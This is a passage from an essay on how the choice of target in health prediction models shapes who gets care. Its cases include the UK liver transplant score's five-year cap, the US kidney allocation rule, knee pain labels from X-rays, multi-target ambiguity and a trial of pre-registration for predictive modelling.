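The developer of the cost model never had to announce its target before using it, so nobody can know whether outsiders would have objected. Transplant agencies in the United Kingdom and the United States did announce their targets and ask for comments. In 2015 a British patient group pointed out a serious flaw in the planned target for allocating livers, but the agency began using it three years later. In the United States, the national transplant network replaced a proposed kidney score with a different rule in response to objections.

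### What the liver score measures

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which manages organ donation in the UK, introduced its National Liver Offering Scheme on March 20, 2018. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that NHSBT previously offered livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose a patient by estimated need. Under the new scheme, a computer ranks adults across the country for each liver from a donor who died of a brain injury. Centres still choose who gets livers from donors whose hearts had stopped.

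According to the British Liver Trust, a charity, the planners considered three goals: giving priority to the sickest patients (need), to those likely to live longest after a transplant (utility), or to those who would gain the most extra life from one (benefit). The developers built one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then used a separate set of past patients to simulate who would have received each liver under each model alone and under the two combined. They compared the resulting deaths on the waiting list and years of life, and chose the combination.

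They called it the Transplant Benefit Score. Write *S*ₜ(*d*) for the predicted chance that a patient is alive *d* days after receiving the liver on offer, and *S*ₙ(*d*) for the chance without a transplant. The score is

∫₀¹⁸²⁵ *S*ₜ(*d*) d*d* − ∫₀¹⁸²⁵ *S*ₙ(*d*) d*d*.

Each integral gives the number of days the patient can expect to live out of the next 1,825 (five years). The score is the difference between the two integrals. A patient who would live exactly five years after a transplant and one who would live forty both count as living 1,825 days.

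People who read about the scheme could easily have missed the importance of the five-year limit. On its public page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant tells readers to expect more life-years from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list, but does not mention five years. In a question-and-answer leaflet, NHS Blood and Transplant (2018) explained that the score used 7 donor and 21 patient characteristics, and described the aim as finding who would "live the longest with the transplant". The British Liver Trust does mention five years, but describes the score as comparing people's chances of being alive at that point, which is not what the score compares. Without a transplant, a patient who would die next month and one who would die in four years both have no chance of being alive in five years, but the score treats them very differently.

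Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the agency's publicity reflects the common mistake of looking for unfairness in a model's inputs, even though the target often matters more.

### How the cap ranks older patients first

Attia and colleagues (2024), quoted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), modelled the score using records of patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh and representative synthetic data. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. Older and younger patients had very different benefit scores, although they were equally ill by three standard measures of liver disease. On the British measure, UKELD, which uses a few blood tests, both groups had a median of 56.

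| Median, in days | Aged 60 or older | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Difference between these medians | 1,336 | 712 |
| Actual Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Subtracting one median from another is only an illustration, because the agency calculates the score for each patient. The median of the differences need not equal the difference of the medians, although the two are close here.

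In the third row, the older group leads by 624 days, 598 of which come from predicted survival without a transplant. Predicted survival with a transplant barely affects the ranking because, as Narayanan and colleagues explain, about 85% of recipients live at least five years, so nearly everyone's predicted survival after a transplant is close to the maximum. The score, which the agency introduced to measure benefit, therefore mostly measures need.

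The cap also limits younger patients' scores. Someone expected to live 861 days without a transplant cannot score more than 964 (1,825 − 861), even if the operation is certain to succeed and the patient then lives to 90. That maximum is well below the older group's median.

A longer horizon could reverse the ranking, but it might have to be much longer. Take the medians above as the gains over the first five years, and suppose that 85% of both groups are alive at the end of that time if they receive a transplant. Suppose also that the older survivors live another 8 years on average and the younger ones another 24. Without a transplant, none of the older patients and 15% of the younger ones reach five years, and those 15% live another 5 years on average. If each group dies at a steady rate after year five, the gains look like this:

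| Years counted | Gain for an older patient (years) | Gain for a younger patient (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| 15 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 9.4 | 10.7 |
| No limit | 10.5 | 21.6 |

The survival figures after year five are invented, so the crossover at about 16 years doesn't apply to real patients. But the example shows that raising the limit from five years to ten might not change the order, because most transplant recipients in both groups would still be alive for much of that time.

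Attia and colleagues found that an older patient could score high enough to be likely to get an offer while being too well to meet the minimum criteria for a transplant (a UKELD of 49). Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to get the same priority. In a *Financial Times* investigation quoted by Narayanan and colleagues, Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, said patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

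Older patients may still have a good claim to go first. If they would die in nine months while equally ill younger patients would live more than two years, a doctor trying to prevent deaths on the waiting list would also choose them. Attia and colleagues report that the scheme moved livers from younger to older patients and made death rates more equal across ages. But they doubt that the predictions are accurate, because the waiting-list data may be biased and the follow-up was short. Agediscrimination.info reports that younger patients also waited longer before 2018, so the cap can't explain the whole difference in waiting times.

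### The objection in 2015

On March 11, 2015, Walmsley responded to the plans in *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed* on behalf of PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis. Doctors typically diagnose this bile duct disease when patients are in their twenties or thirties. Walmsley agreed with ranking patients by benefit but objected that the cap "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients", because it left out most of the years they stood to gain. She added that young adults who had to wait for years would lose time for careers and families.

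She needed no access to the model or to patient data to make her argument. Anyone who knew that the score stopped counting at five years, and that a 30-year-old could live for decades after a transplant, could have reached the same conclusion. Disclosure let an outsider find the flaw before the scheme affected any patients, which is what supporters of registration hope for.

Narayanan and colleagues quote the developers as saying they set the cap because five years of follow-up data "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not. But leaving out the later years treats them as worth nothing, and for a 30-year-old almost any rough estimate would have been more accurate. The developers could have predicted the first five years from their data and added an estimate for the rest, stating how uncertain it was.

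*Liver National Offering Scheme for DBD Adult Donor Livers* (2017) is NHS Blood and Transplant's plan for monitoring the scheme. The agency's advisers had agreed to rank patients by expected benefit before its staff wrote the plan. The cap was still in place when the scheme started.

### Results and corrections after launch

The best defence of the score is Allen and colleagues' finding that waiting-list mortality fell significantly in the scheme's first two years. They also found that patients survived longer after joining the list and that survival after transplants did not get worse, and they concluded that the scheme had met its objectives.

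This was a before-and-after comparison, however, and NHSBT introduced the score at the same time as it began sharing livers nationally instead of regionally. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing helped by getting livers to very ill patients in areas that previously had too few. They also think the new score may assess need better than the old one. In either case, the fall in deaths would not show that a five-year measure of benefit was the right target.

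The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that in the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill to stay on the list within a year of joining it. Since then, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so the score may not have caused the worse results. The age mix of people receiving these livers changed significantly over the period, although the median age of adults joining the list stayed between 54 and 56.

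NHSBT did correct another error affecting people with liver cancer. The score predicted that, other things being equal, a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than one without, so cancer patients rarely received livers in its first three years. Narayanan and colleagues trace this to separate models for the two groups, built from different sets of patients. In a *Lancet* reply cited by a commenter on the essay, Raj and colleagues argued that the issue was more complicated, because young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants when the cancer returns.

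The scheme's monitoring committee had noticed that cancer patients were getting few offers, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group, which advises NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), agreed to review the problem, according to an NHSBT paper. Statisticians got unexpected results when they tried to update the score. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) records that they investigated the effect of using the earliest patients as the baseline, and that in spring 2021 the advisers agreed to use patients who had joined the list between 2013 and 2016 instead. The new estimates took effect on October 4, 2022, almost three years after the group agreed to the review. In April 2025, patient charities were still asking whether the change had worked.

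The 2022 correction changed the model's estimates but not its target, as when a trial recalibrates a measuring instrument but keeps the same endpoint. NHSBT had planned from the start to update the estimates regularly, but patients who objected to the cap needed NHSBT to reconsider what the score was estimating.

NHSBT also changed the liver scheme by accident when it updated its separate kidney and pancreas schemes on September 11, 2019. This "unexpected and untested change," as NHSBT's own review calls it, altered how many patients appeared as named candidates when the computer matched a liver. Staff removed it eight days later. A public commitment to a target would not have prevented this, because the target stayed the same while the software applied it differently. NHSBT needed to retest the whole system after changing any part of it.

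### The 2025 review

In November 2023 the *Financial Times* published its investigation, which centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with several genetic conditions. Narayanan and colleagues recount that Meredith learned of the score by accident, and that NHS staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it. Her doctors could not override it, and she had nowhere to appeal. She eventually discovered how heavily it depended on age by using an online calculator that Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who had studied the score, built with his team.

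NHSBT then reviewed the scheme, and in March 2025 the British Liver Trust was helping it survey patients. On April 14, seven patient organisations submitted a joint response, which PSC Support published. They repeated Walmsley's objection from ten years earlier and noted that more data had become available since. They asked NHSBT to consider survival beyond five years, take quality of life into account, review the weight given to age, and submit the calculation to peer review. One patient who received a transplant at 39 had waited more than three years and was too ill to work for much of that time.

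The draft recommendations went further than a longer horizon. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response dated September 29, 2025, the review committee proposed these changes:

- a score based on need, using clinical factors beyond UKELD and possibly quality of life
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- a way for patients to appeal against their priority
- a public tool for calculating scores

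Changing the stated target to need would bring it closer to what the current score mostly measures. It could also help younger patients without requiring predictions of survival decades ahead, because equally ill people would get similar priority whatever their age. Attia and colleagues note that the American and Eurotransplant systems (Eurotransplant shares organs among several European countries) already leave age out of their liver rankings. The charities' proposal would instead have given younger patients credit for the extra years they could expect to live.

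The committee also acknowledged in its draft that changes its advisers had already agreed on had gone unimplemented for more than five years, a delay that PSC Support called "deeply concerning". NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) still included the old scheme in October 2025. That winter, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-authored Attia's critique of the score he was now helping to replace.

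### The kidney score that Americans rejected

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the US rules under federal oversight, faced the opposite complaint because its proposed score counted patients' whole lives. For years, the rules had allocated kidneys from deceased donors largely by waiting time, and the network began work on a replacement in the early 2000s. David Robinson tells the story in *Voices in the Code* (2022), which Narayanan and colleagues recommend as evidence that public participation can uncover flaws developers had not anticipated.

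By 2007 the network's kidney committee was presenting a score called life years from transplant. Like the British liver score, it subtracted predicted survival without a transplant from predicted survival with one. But it had no five-year limit, and it counted a year on dialysis as less than a year with a working kidney. Young people have more years to gain, so they tended to score higher.

The network simulated the effects and showed the public that the score would move kidneys from older patients to younger ones. Older patients and their supporters called this age discrimination. Other critics thought the formula was too complicated, or doubted that anyone could predict an individual's survival well enough to allocate kidneys this way.

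Both countries started with the same idea, extra life from a transplant, yet the British cap disadvantaged younger patients and the American lifetime score disadvantaged older ones. More follow-up data would have made both predictions more accurate, but each agency would still have had to decide how to weigh thirty extra years for one patient against ten for another.

In 2011 the committee proposed a compromise that would give the best fifth of kidneys to the patients likely to live longest and offer the rest first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The committee dropped the age matching after federal officials raised concerns that it would conflict with the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, which restricts age discrimination in programmes that receive federal money.

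The network's board approved the final rule in June 2013, and it took effect on December 4, 2014. The best 20% of kidneys go first to the 20% of adults predicted to survive longest after a transplant, based on age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any previous transplant. For most other kidneys, waiting time again counts heavily, with extra priority for patients who are hard to match. Age therefore still directly affects adults' priority, but mainly for about a fifth of the kidneys.

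The new rule also counts waiting time from the day a patient begins regular dialysis, even if a doctor doesn't put them on the list until years later. Under the old rule, waiting time partly measured access to a specialist, much as health spending partly measures access to a doctor, and late referral disproportionately affected Black patients. The change reduced that problem without using race in the formula.

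### Why comments changed one target and not the other

American objectors could appeal to people who had not designed the score. The committee needed its board's approval, the board worked under federal oversight, and a civil rights law applied to the result. Once federal officials questioned age matching, the committee could not just acknowledge objections and proceed unchanged.

British patients were represented among the advisers but had no veto. The British Liver Trust was represented on the Liver Advisory Group when it helped develop the score (British Liver Trust's *New system for allocating livers for transplant is now live* (2018)). Allen and colleagues list an M. Walmsley, apparently the author of the 2015 objection, among the members of the advisers' core group up to 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Liver Patient Group* describes a separate patient forum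 where people can seek information and "raise any concerns". But the Liver Advisory Group only advises NHS Blood and Transplant, whose medical director and senior managers make the final decisions. They could proceed despite a correct objection, without having to persuade anyone outside the agency that it was wrong.

The American simulations also showed people roughly how many kidneys each age group stood to gain or lose. The British developers chose their score by comparing total deaths and total years of life, which can improve even when one group does worse. Narayanan and colleagues note that even when the developers discussed the cap as a limitation in a 2024 paper, they did not mention that it lowered younger patients' priority. Walmsley had the right argument in 2015, but a table showing a median score of 706 for younger patients and 1,317 for older ones would have been much harder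 to dismiss.

The American network regularly includes this kind of information in its proposals. *Liver and Intestine Distribution Using Distance from Donor Hospital* (Miller, 2018), a paper for the network's board on a later liver policy, has separate sections on whether public comments changed the proposal and on the proposal's effects by age, sex, race and socioeconomic status. A developer registering a health AI target could likewise publish the expected results for each group and a written answer to each serious objection.

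Two cases are too few to separate these causes. The kidney score openly favoured younger patients, so its opponents had an easier case to make than Walmsley, who had to explain the effect of a technical limit. Older kidney patients were also a large group, whereas she spoke for people with an uncommon disease.

The American process took about a decade, and Narayanan and colleagues point out that a far worse system stayed in place throughout. The British agency, NHSBT, launched its score three years after Walmsley's objection and finished reviewing it more than ten years after the objection. Both countries therefore took about a decade to deal with the complaints about age, but the Americans did so before launch and the British afterwards. Waiting does harm when the old system is also unfair, and NHSBT may have saved lives by starting earlier. It could have started then and also set a fixed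 date for reconsidering the cap once longer follow-up became available.

NHSBT has since shown that it can change an allocation rule quickly once it decides to. On December 2, 2026, it announced that children would get much higher priority for hearts from adult donors, starting the following week. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that the old rule placed children behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older. Doctors and families had pressed for the change because children were waiting five times as long as adults.

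## Better targets found by exploration: knee pain and multiple health-need labels

A rule that held developers to their first target could also stop them from switching to a fairer one. Obermeyer and colleagues found a better label than cost by training three models and comparing the patients each one picked. Later work on knee X-rays found that patients' reports of pain were, in at least one respect, a better label than the grade radiologists normally use. Other researchers have since measured how much changing the target can alter who gets help, but a developer could use the same method equally well to find a convenient target.

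### Predicting pain instead of the radiologist's grade

Knee osteoarthritis affects about one in ten people over 60. Radiologists judge its severity from X-rays using the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4. Kellgren and Lawrence developed the grade in White British populations and published it in 1957.

In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade of knee damage. Something outside the knee, such as stress, might make the same damage hurt more, or their knees might differ in ways the grade does not measure. The cause affects which treatment would help, since knee surgery does not treat stress.

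Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021), including Obermeyer, looked for missed signs of disease in X-rays from 4,172 patients who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Counting each knee at each visit separately gave 36,369 observations. Patients also filled in a questionnaire that scored pain in each knee from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning worse pain. Black patients scored 10.6 points lower on average than other patients.

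The team trained a neural network to predict the pain score from the X-ray alone. Reported pain depends on much besides the knee, but the network could predict only the part that correlates with something in the image. The team also trained it to predict 19 standard X-ray features, including the grade, to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns, but chose between versions by how well they predicted pain.

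To compare the two measures of severity, the researchers fitted the equation

pain = *a* + *b* × group + *c* × severity,

where "group" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else. The size of *b* is the gap in pain that remains between patients with equally severe disease. If a measure of severity captures the reason for the gap, *b* shrinks towards zero. They repeated the analysis for income and education.

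| Gap in pain score between | No adjustment | Adjusted for the grade | Adjusted for the network's score | Share the grade accounts for | Share the network accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower- and higher-income patients | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Patients without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

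The results could affect who gets a knee replacement. Compared with other patients, Black patients in the study had 0.78 times the odds of knee surgery and 2.17 times the odds of taking opioids. If surgeons considered only knees with severe pain and a grade of at least 3, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify. Replacing the grade with the network's score, while counting the same total number of knees as severe, would raise this to 22%. This was a simulation, so it could not show whether the newly eligible patients would benefit from surgery.

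### Doubts about the pain score

In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) point out that Pierson and colleagues assume the extra pain comes from inside the knee without giving a causal explanation. Pierson's team also could not say which features of the knee the network was using.

This is a serious weakness, because neural networks can find patterns in X-rays that have nothing to do with disease. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed this with X-rays from the same source, the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Their models could "predict" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t*. The models relied on clues such as differences in X-ray equipment, and when the researchers removed one clue, the models used another. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024)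 found that patients and their outcomes varied significantly between the clinics that supplied the images, so a model might predict outcomes partly by recognising the clinic.

Pierson and colleagues had tested whether the network relied on recognising the clinic. They trained it on four of the five clinics and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each clinic. On average, it accounted for 31% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 7% for the grade. Recognising the clinic may have contributed to the original 43%, but the networks in this test also had less training data, which could explain some of the drop.

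A network might also recognise race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes work in which networks identified patients' race from chest X-rays and other scans. If the pain score partly encoded race, *b* would shrink even if the score contained no new information about the knee. Pierson and colleagues showed that the score still predicted pain after they controlled for race, income and education, so it contains other information, but race could still account for some of the 43%.

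An experiment the team ran for a different reason is more convincing. They trained a network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain, yet it still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but mixed samples averaged 4.9 times as much as the grade. The team took the difference as evidence that diverse training data helps. It probably does, but some of the difference could have come from the mixed-sample networks recognising race.

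The comparison also favoured the network because the team judged both measures against the pain score but had trained only the network to predict it. They partly corrected for this by converting each grade into the pain score it best predicted. The network's score also predicted which knees would get worse by the standard grade, so it probably captured something about the disease. But neither measure predicts an individual's pain well, since the network explained 16% of the variation in pain and the grade 10%.

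### A label that reviewers would have approved

If a developer had registered the Kellgren–Lawrence grade as the label for a knee X-ray model, a review panel would probably have approved it, because the grade was precise and doctors had used it for decades. Researchers still treat it as the standard. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) describes an AI system built to reproduce the grade, and notes that patients typically need at least a grade of 3 to be considered for a knee replacement. Even *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, which studies the kind of gap Pierson and colleagues examined, measures severity with Kellgren–Lawrence grades assigned by a deep learning model.

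Earlier studies had reported that the grade left most of the racial gap in pain unexplained, so a well-read panel would have known this. But researchers had generally taken it as a sign that the cause lay outside the knee. Someone had to try a different label to find out whether the grade missed causes inside the knee.

This is a good argument against making developers keep an approved label, but a weaker one against pre-registration. Pierson and colleagues had a reason to suspect the grade and a reason to choose pain, rather than trying dozens of labels and reporting the best. They set aside 1,295 patients before any analysis and decided on their main analyses before looking at that group's data. They could have registered that plan, including the comparison with the grade, and still made the same discovery.

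### How to measure the effect of a target

The care-management data leave more room for choice because a developer can combine several labels in any proportion. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to measure how that choice affects individual patients and groups.

They begin with a single target. A programme has *k* places and gives them to the *k* people with the highest scores. The developer trains a baseline model *h*₀ that makes the error *L* as small as possible, but other models may do almost as well. The set of near-optimal models is

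{*h* : *L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(*h*₀) + ε},

where ε is the extra error the developer will tolerate. A person is "flippable" if some model in this set would reverse the baseline model's decision about them. Top-*k* ambiguity is the share of people who are flippable. A second version counts only the people the baseline selects, and gives the share of them that some near-optimal model would leave out. Holding *k* fixed matters because two models could otherwise disagree simply because one of them selected more people.

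In linear regression, a person's score is *x*ᵀ*w*, where *x* lists the person's features and *w* the weights on them. If the developer first transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and on a common scale, the near-optimal models are those whose weights lie in a ball around the baseline weights *w*₀, defined by ‖*w* − *w*₀‖² ≤ ε. Moving from *w*₀ to any other point in the ball can change the difference between two people's scores by at most √ε × ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖.

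Suppose one patient scores 0.3 below another, and the distance between their features is 2. If √ε is 0.1, the difference in their scores can change by at most 0.2, so the first patient can never overtake the second. If √ε is 0.2, it can change by 0.4, and some near-optimal model reverses their order. If there are at least *k* others whom a patient can never overtake, that patient can never get a place. When shortcuts like this don't settle a patient's case, Watson-Daniels and colleagues use integer programming, an optimisation method, to find the best and worst rank any near-optimal model would give that patient.

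With several targets, the developer trains a separate model for each, puts the predictions on a common scale and adds them up:

score(*x*) = α₁*ŷ*₁(*x*) + α₂*ŷ*₂(*x*) + … + αₘ*ŷ*ₘ(*x*).

The weights α cannot be negative and must sum to 1. Putting all the weight on one prediction is the same as choosing a single target. Multi-target ambiguity is the share of people who would be among the *k* people selected under some weights but not others. To study a group, Watson-Daniels and colleagues search for the weights that put the fewest, or the most, of its members among those selected.

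An invented example with three patients and one place shows how much the weights can matter.

| Patient | Predicted cost | Predicted illness | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Cost alone selects A, illness alone selects C, and any weight on cost between 0.3 and 0.7 selects B. If B is the only Black patient, the share of places going to Black patients can be 0% or 100%, and the developer could give a respectable reason for either choice.

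In linear regression, training one model on a combined label gives the same scores as training a model on each label and combining the predictions. A developer who registered "an index of cost and illness" could therefore still choose among all three patients. The entry would have to state the weights and the scaling method, which also affects the ranking.

### Results on the care-management data

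Watson-Daniels and colleagues applied the method to artificial records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which were designed to resemble the hospital's real ones. They first repeated the comparison of total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions as labels. As before, the choice of label changed the Black share of the top 3% of patients much more than it changed the share of costs or illness those patients accounted for.

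They then used separate data to find the weights that selected the most Black patients, and checked the result on patients kept out of the search. The best combination put 95% of the weight on chronic conditions, 5% on total cost and none on avoidable cost. This is nearly the same as predicting chronic conditions alone, so here the more elaborate search largely confirmed a label the earlier study had already tried.

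Changing the target also affected more decisions than changing the model. Among near-optimal models of a single target, ambiguity levelled off at slightly over 2% for total cost and just over 1% for chronic conditions. Across the three targets, it was nearly 5%. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the paper defines the single-target figures as shares of the selected patients and the three-target figure as a share of everyone. The weights could also take any value, whereas the single-target models had to stay close to the best achievable accuracy.

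When the programme took the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected would have got a place whatever weights were used. A hospital can defend those choices without settling which target is right. Somebody still has to choose and justify the weights that decide the remaining places.

### The same search with a worse purpose

Watson-Daniels and colleagues maximised the number of Black patients selected, but their program can also minimise it. A developer could just as easily search for the weights that save an insurer the most money. In the care-management data, the three labels captured similar amounts of cost and illness, so a harmful choice would not have looked obviously worse on the usual performance measures.

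In another experiment, they constructed data in which most members of a protected group were middle-aged. A model of one target gave young patients the highest scores, and a model of the second favoured old patients for some versions of that target. Neither model ranked the middle-aged first, but a weighted combination of the two did. Although the goal was to help the protected group, a developer could use the same technique to favour profitable customers through targets that seem unrelated to profit.

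A developer can easily defend such a choice afterwards, since the method is meant for problems with several reasonable targets. Readers who see only the final weights cannot tell whether the developer chose them to benefit patients. They would need to know what other options the developer had, as with the 27 outcomes in Study 329.

Held-out data helps less here than in the knee study. It can show that a result was a fluke, but a target that favours profitable patients will still favour them in new data.

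*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) suggests that developers test several candidate targets for bias before choosing one, and check whether each predicts other outcomes it should be related to. But *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* notes that researchers rarely have the true outcome to compare the candidates with. In the care-management data, active chronic conditions were both a candidate label and a measure of success, which gave that label an advantage. Laboratory results would be a more independent check, although they too exist only for patients who have been tested.

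### Choosing the fairness measure afterwards

A developer who has seen the results can also choose how to define fairness. Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, use lung cancer screening to show how much the definition matters. Screening finds cancers early but also causes false alarms and unnecessary biopsies. The paper uses a 2% risk of lung cancer as the threshold above which a person can expect more benefit than harm. In data from a large screening trial, 74% of Black participants, 62% of White, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian participants were above that threshold.

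The table gives the approximate risk at which each group would qualify for screening under three rules, each of which someone could call fair.

| Rule | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk threshold for everyone | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Same share of each group screened (62%) | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Same share of cancers missed (about 15%) | 2.3% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

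A Black patient with a 2.2% risk would qualify under the first rule but not under the other two. Coots and colleagues argue that equalising screening rates would harm Black patients by denying some of them a useful scan, and harm Asian and Hispanic patients by screening some who had little to gain.

Their argument applies less directly to a programme with a fixed number of places, where choosing one patient means turning away another. Even there, a higher share of Black patients is not enough to show that a new target is better. The patients it brings in should also need the help more than those they replace. The chronic-conditions label passed this test in the original hospital data, since it also captured more illness.

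Developers usually cannot satisfy every definition of fairness, so they have to choose. Grote and Keeling explain that common fairness measures conflict whenever a disease is more frequent in one group and the model is imperfect. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, with 200 ill in the first and 100 in the second, and a model has equal error rates in both, detecting 80% of the ill and wrongly flagging 10% of the healthy. In the first group, 160 of the 240 people flagged are ill (67%), but in the second only 80 of 170 are (47%), so a positive result is more likely to be correct for patients in the first group.

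A developer could truthfully publish the equal error rates and leave out that a positive result means different things for different groups. Three candidate labels and three fairness measures give the developer nine combinations from which to pick a favourable result, as a trial team can with many endpoints. UnitedHealth's model had equal costs across groups at equal scores, which would have been a favourable result to publish.

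### How teams settle on a target

Registration assumes that a developer decides on a target at some point. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, who also co-wrote the study of multiple targets, watched how this happens during six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) describes turning a business goal into a prediction task as uncertain work that involves many people and much discretion. The right target is rarely obvious, and teams sometimes settle on one even when another seems ethically preferable. Passi and Barocas conclude that attempts to make data science fairer have to address this everyday work. They studied a single team, but their account suggests that a developer who registered a target on the first day would probably need to change it later.

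It is therefore hard to decide when to register the target. Developers who register on the first day may name a target they do not yet understand, while an entry filed at the end would leave out the alternatives they rejected. The knee study suggests that developers could explore freely on some of the data and register a target before opening the rest. Because testing on held-out data cannot reveal a self-serving choice of target, they would also have to publish the targets they considered, the results for each group and their reason for choosing one.

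## Pre-registration tried on predictive models

In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) wrote a registration form meant to stop researchers from adjusting a prediction problem until the results look good. They watched six doctoral students use it. All six committed to a label before training, but they chose four different labels for the same question, and the form included no way to tell which was best.

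### Why a held-out test is not enough

Careful modellers choose between models on a validation set, separate from the training and test sets, and use the test set only once, at the end. The test score is then an unbiased estimate of how well the chosen model predicts its label, but the modellers may have picked that label because it was easy to predict.

Hofman and colleagues give an example from social media. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least 10 reposts can be right almost 100% of the time, but few posts get that many, so a model that always answered "no" would also be right almost every time. With the same data, a model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher could try both versions during training and publish only the yes-or-no one, without misusing the test set.

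### The two stages

Researchers complete stage A before they train anything. They state the research question, the dependent variable (the label) and how it is measured, the features, and how they will build the training and test sets. They also list any filtering of the data, the measures of success, and the baselines, which are simpler models for comparison. They may look at the data first to find missing values or see the range of a variable, but not to see how the features relate to the outcome, even by calculating a correlation.

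Stage B comes after training and validation but before testing. Researchers name the final model and its settings, say whether they have already had access to the test data, and list any secondary analyses they plan. They must also declare any changes to their stage A answers.

A researcher can therefore change the label after seeing validation scores, as long as they record the change. That is a weaker commitment than the ACTT-1 team made, since its statisticians had seen no results when they changed their endpoint. Hofman and colleagues accept this because they want readers to judge the changes for themselves, and because researchers often learn something useful about the problem during training.

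### Six students and twelve possible labels

The students, all from Northwestern, had to predict teenage depression from a 2016 survey of American 12th graders. Hofman and colleagues gave them 24 possible features, like sleep, television and schoolwork, and 12 possible outcome variables. Each outcome was the answer to a question about attitudes, such as whether life seemed meaningless or how happy the teenager was.

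Before the session, the students received a copy of the training data with the values in each column shuffled separately. They could see how many teenagers gave each answer and how many left it blank, but not which habits went with unhappiness. This is an easy way to blind a developer who works with existing records. In a health model, full shuffling would also hide whether a label such as cost understates illness in some groups, so a developer could keep each patient's group, candidate labels and independent health measures together and shuffle only the features.

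Each student then had 90 minutes to explore the data, complete both stages, train a model and answer questions. Some ran out of time, so Hofman and colleagues later calculated four of the six test results themselves.

| Student | Survey item chosen as the label | Form of the label | Result before the test | Result on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life often seems meaningless | Five answers | 91% correct (training data) | 34% correct |
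| 2 | Happy these days | Numerical scale | Unfinished | 11% of variation explained |
| 3 | Happy these days | Three answers, with blanks as a fourth | 64% correct | 64% correct |
| 4 | Good to be alive | Five answers | 54% correct (training data) | 40% correct |
| 5 | Satisfied with myself | Two groups of answers | 70% correct | 71% correct |
| 6 | Good to be alive | Five answers | 44% correct | 44% correct |

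Student 5 has the best score, but choosing between two groups is easier than choosing between five answers. A researcher who tried all these versions and wanted to claim that depression is predictable would probably have published that one.

The students found it hard to commit to one plan. Several listed options they might try until the researchers reminded them to choose. Student 3 wanted to register both a classification and a numerical version of the problem, and student 2 considered two ways of filling in missing answers. Student 4 registered one way of filling them in and came to prefer another during training, but kept to the plan because of the protocol.

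Hofman and colleagues also asked what the students would do if the test result were lower than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described steps that would reuse the test data, such as changing the model's size or settings and testing again. That would turn the test set into a second validation set, and the final score would be too optimistic unless they reported every attempt. One of these three was student 1, who had skipped validation and whose accuracy fell from 91% to 34%.

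Five of the six students saw benefits in the protocol, and four said it would discourage researchers from choosing outcomes or metrics after seeing results. Student 5 noted that a motivated researcher could register a plan and then depart from it without saying so. Student 6 proposed automatic, time-stamped logs of data preparation and training, which would make this harder.

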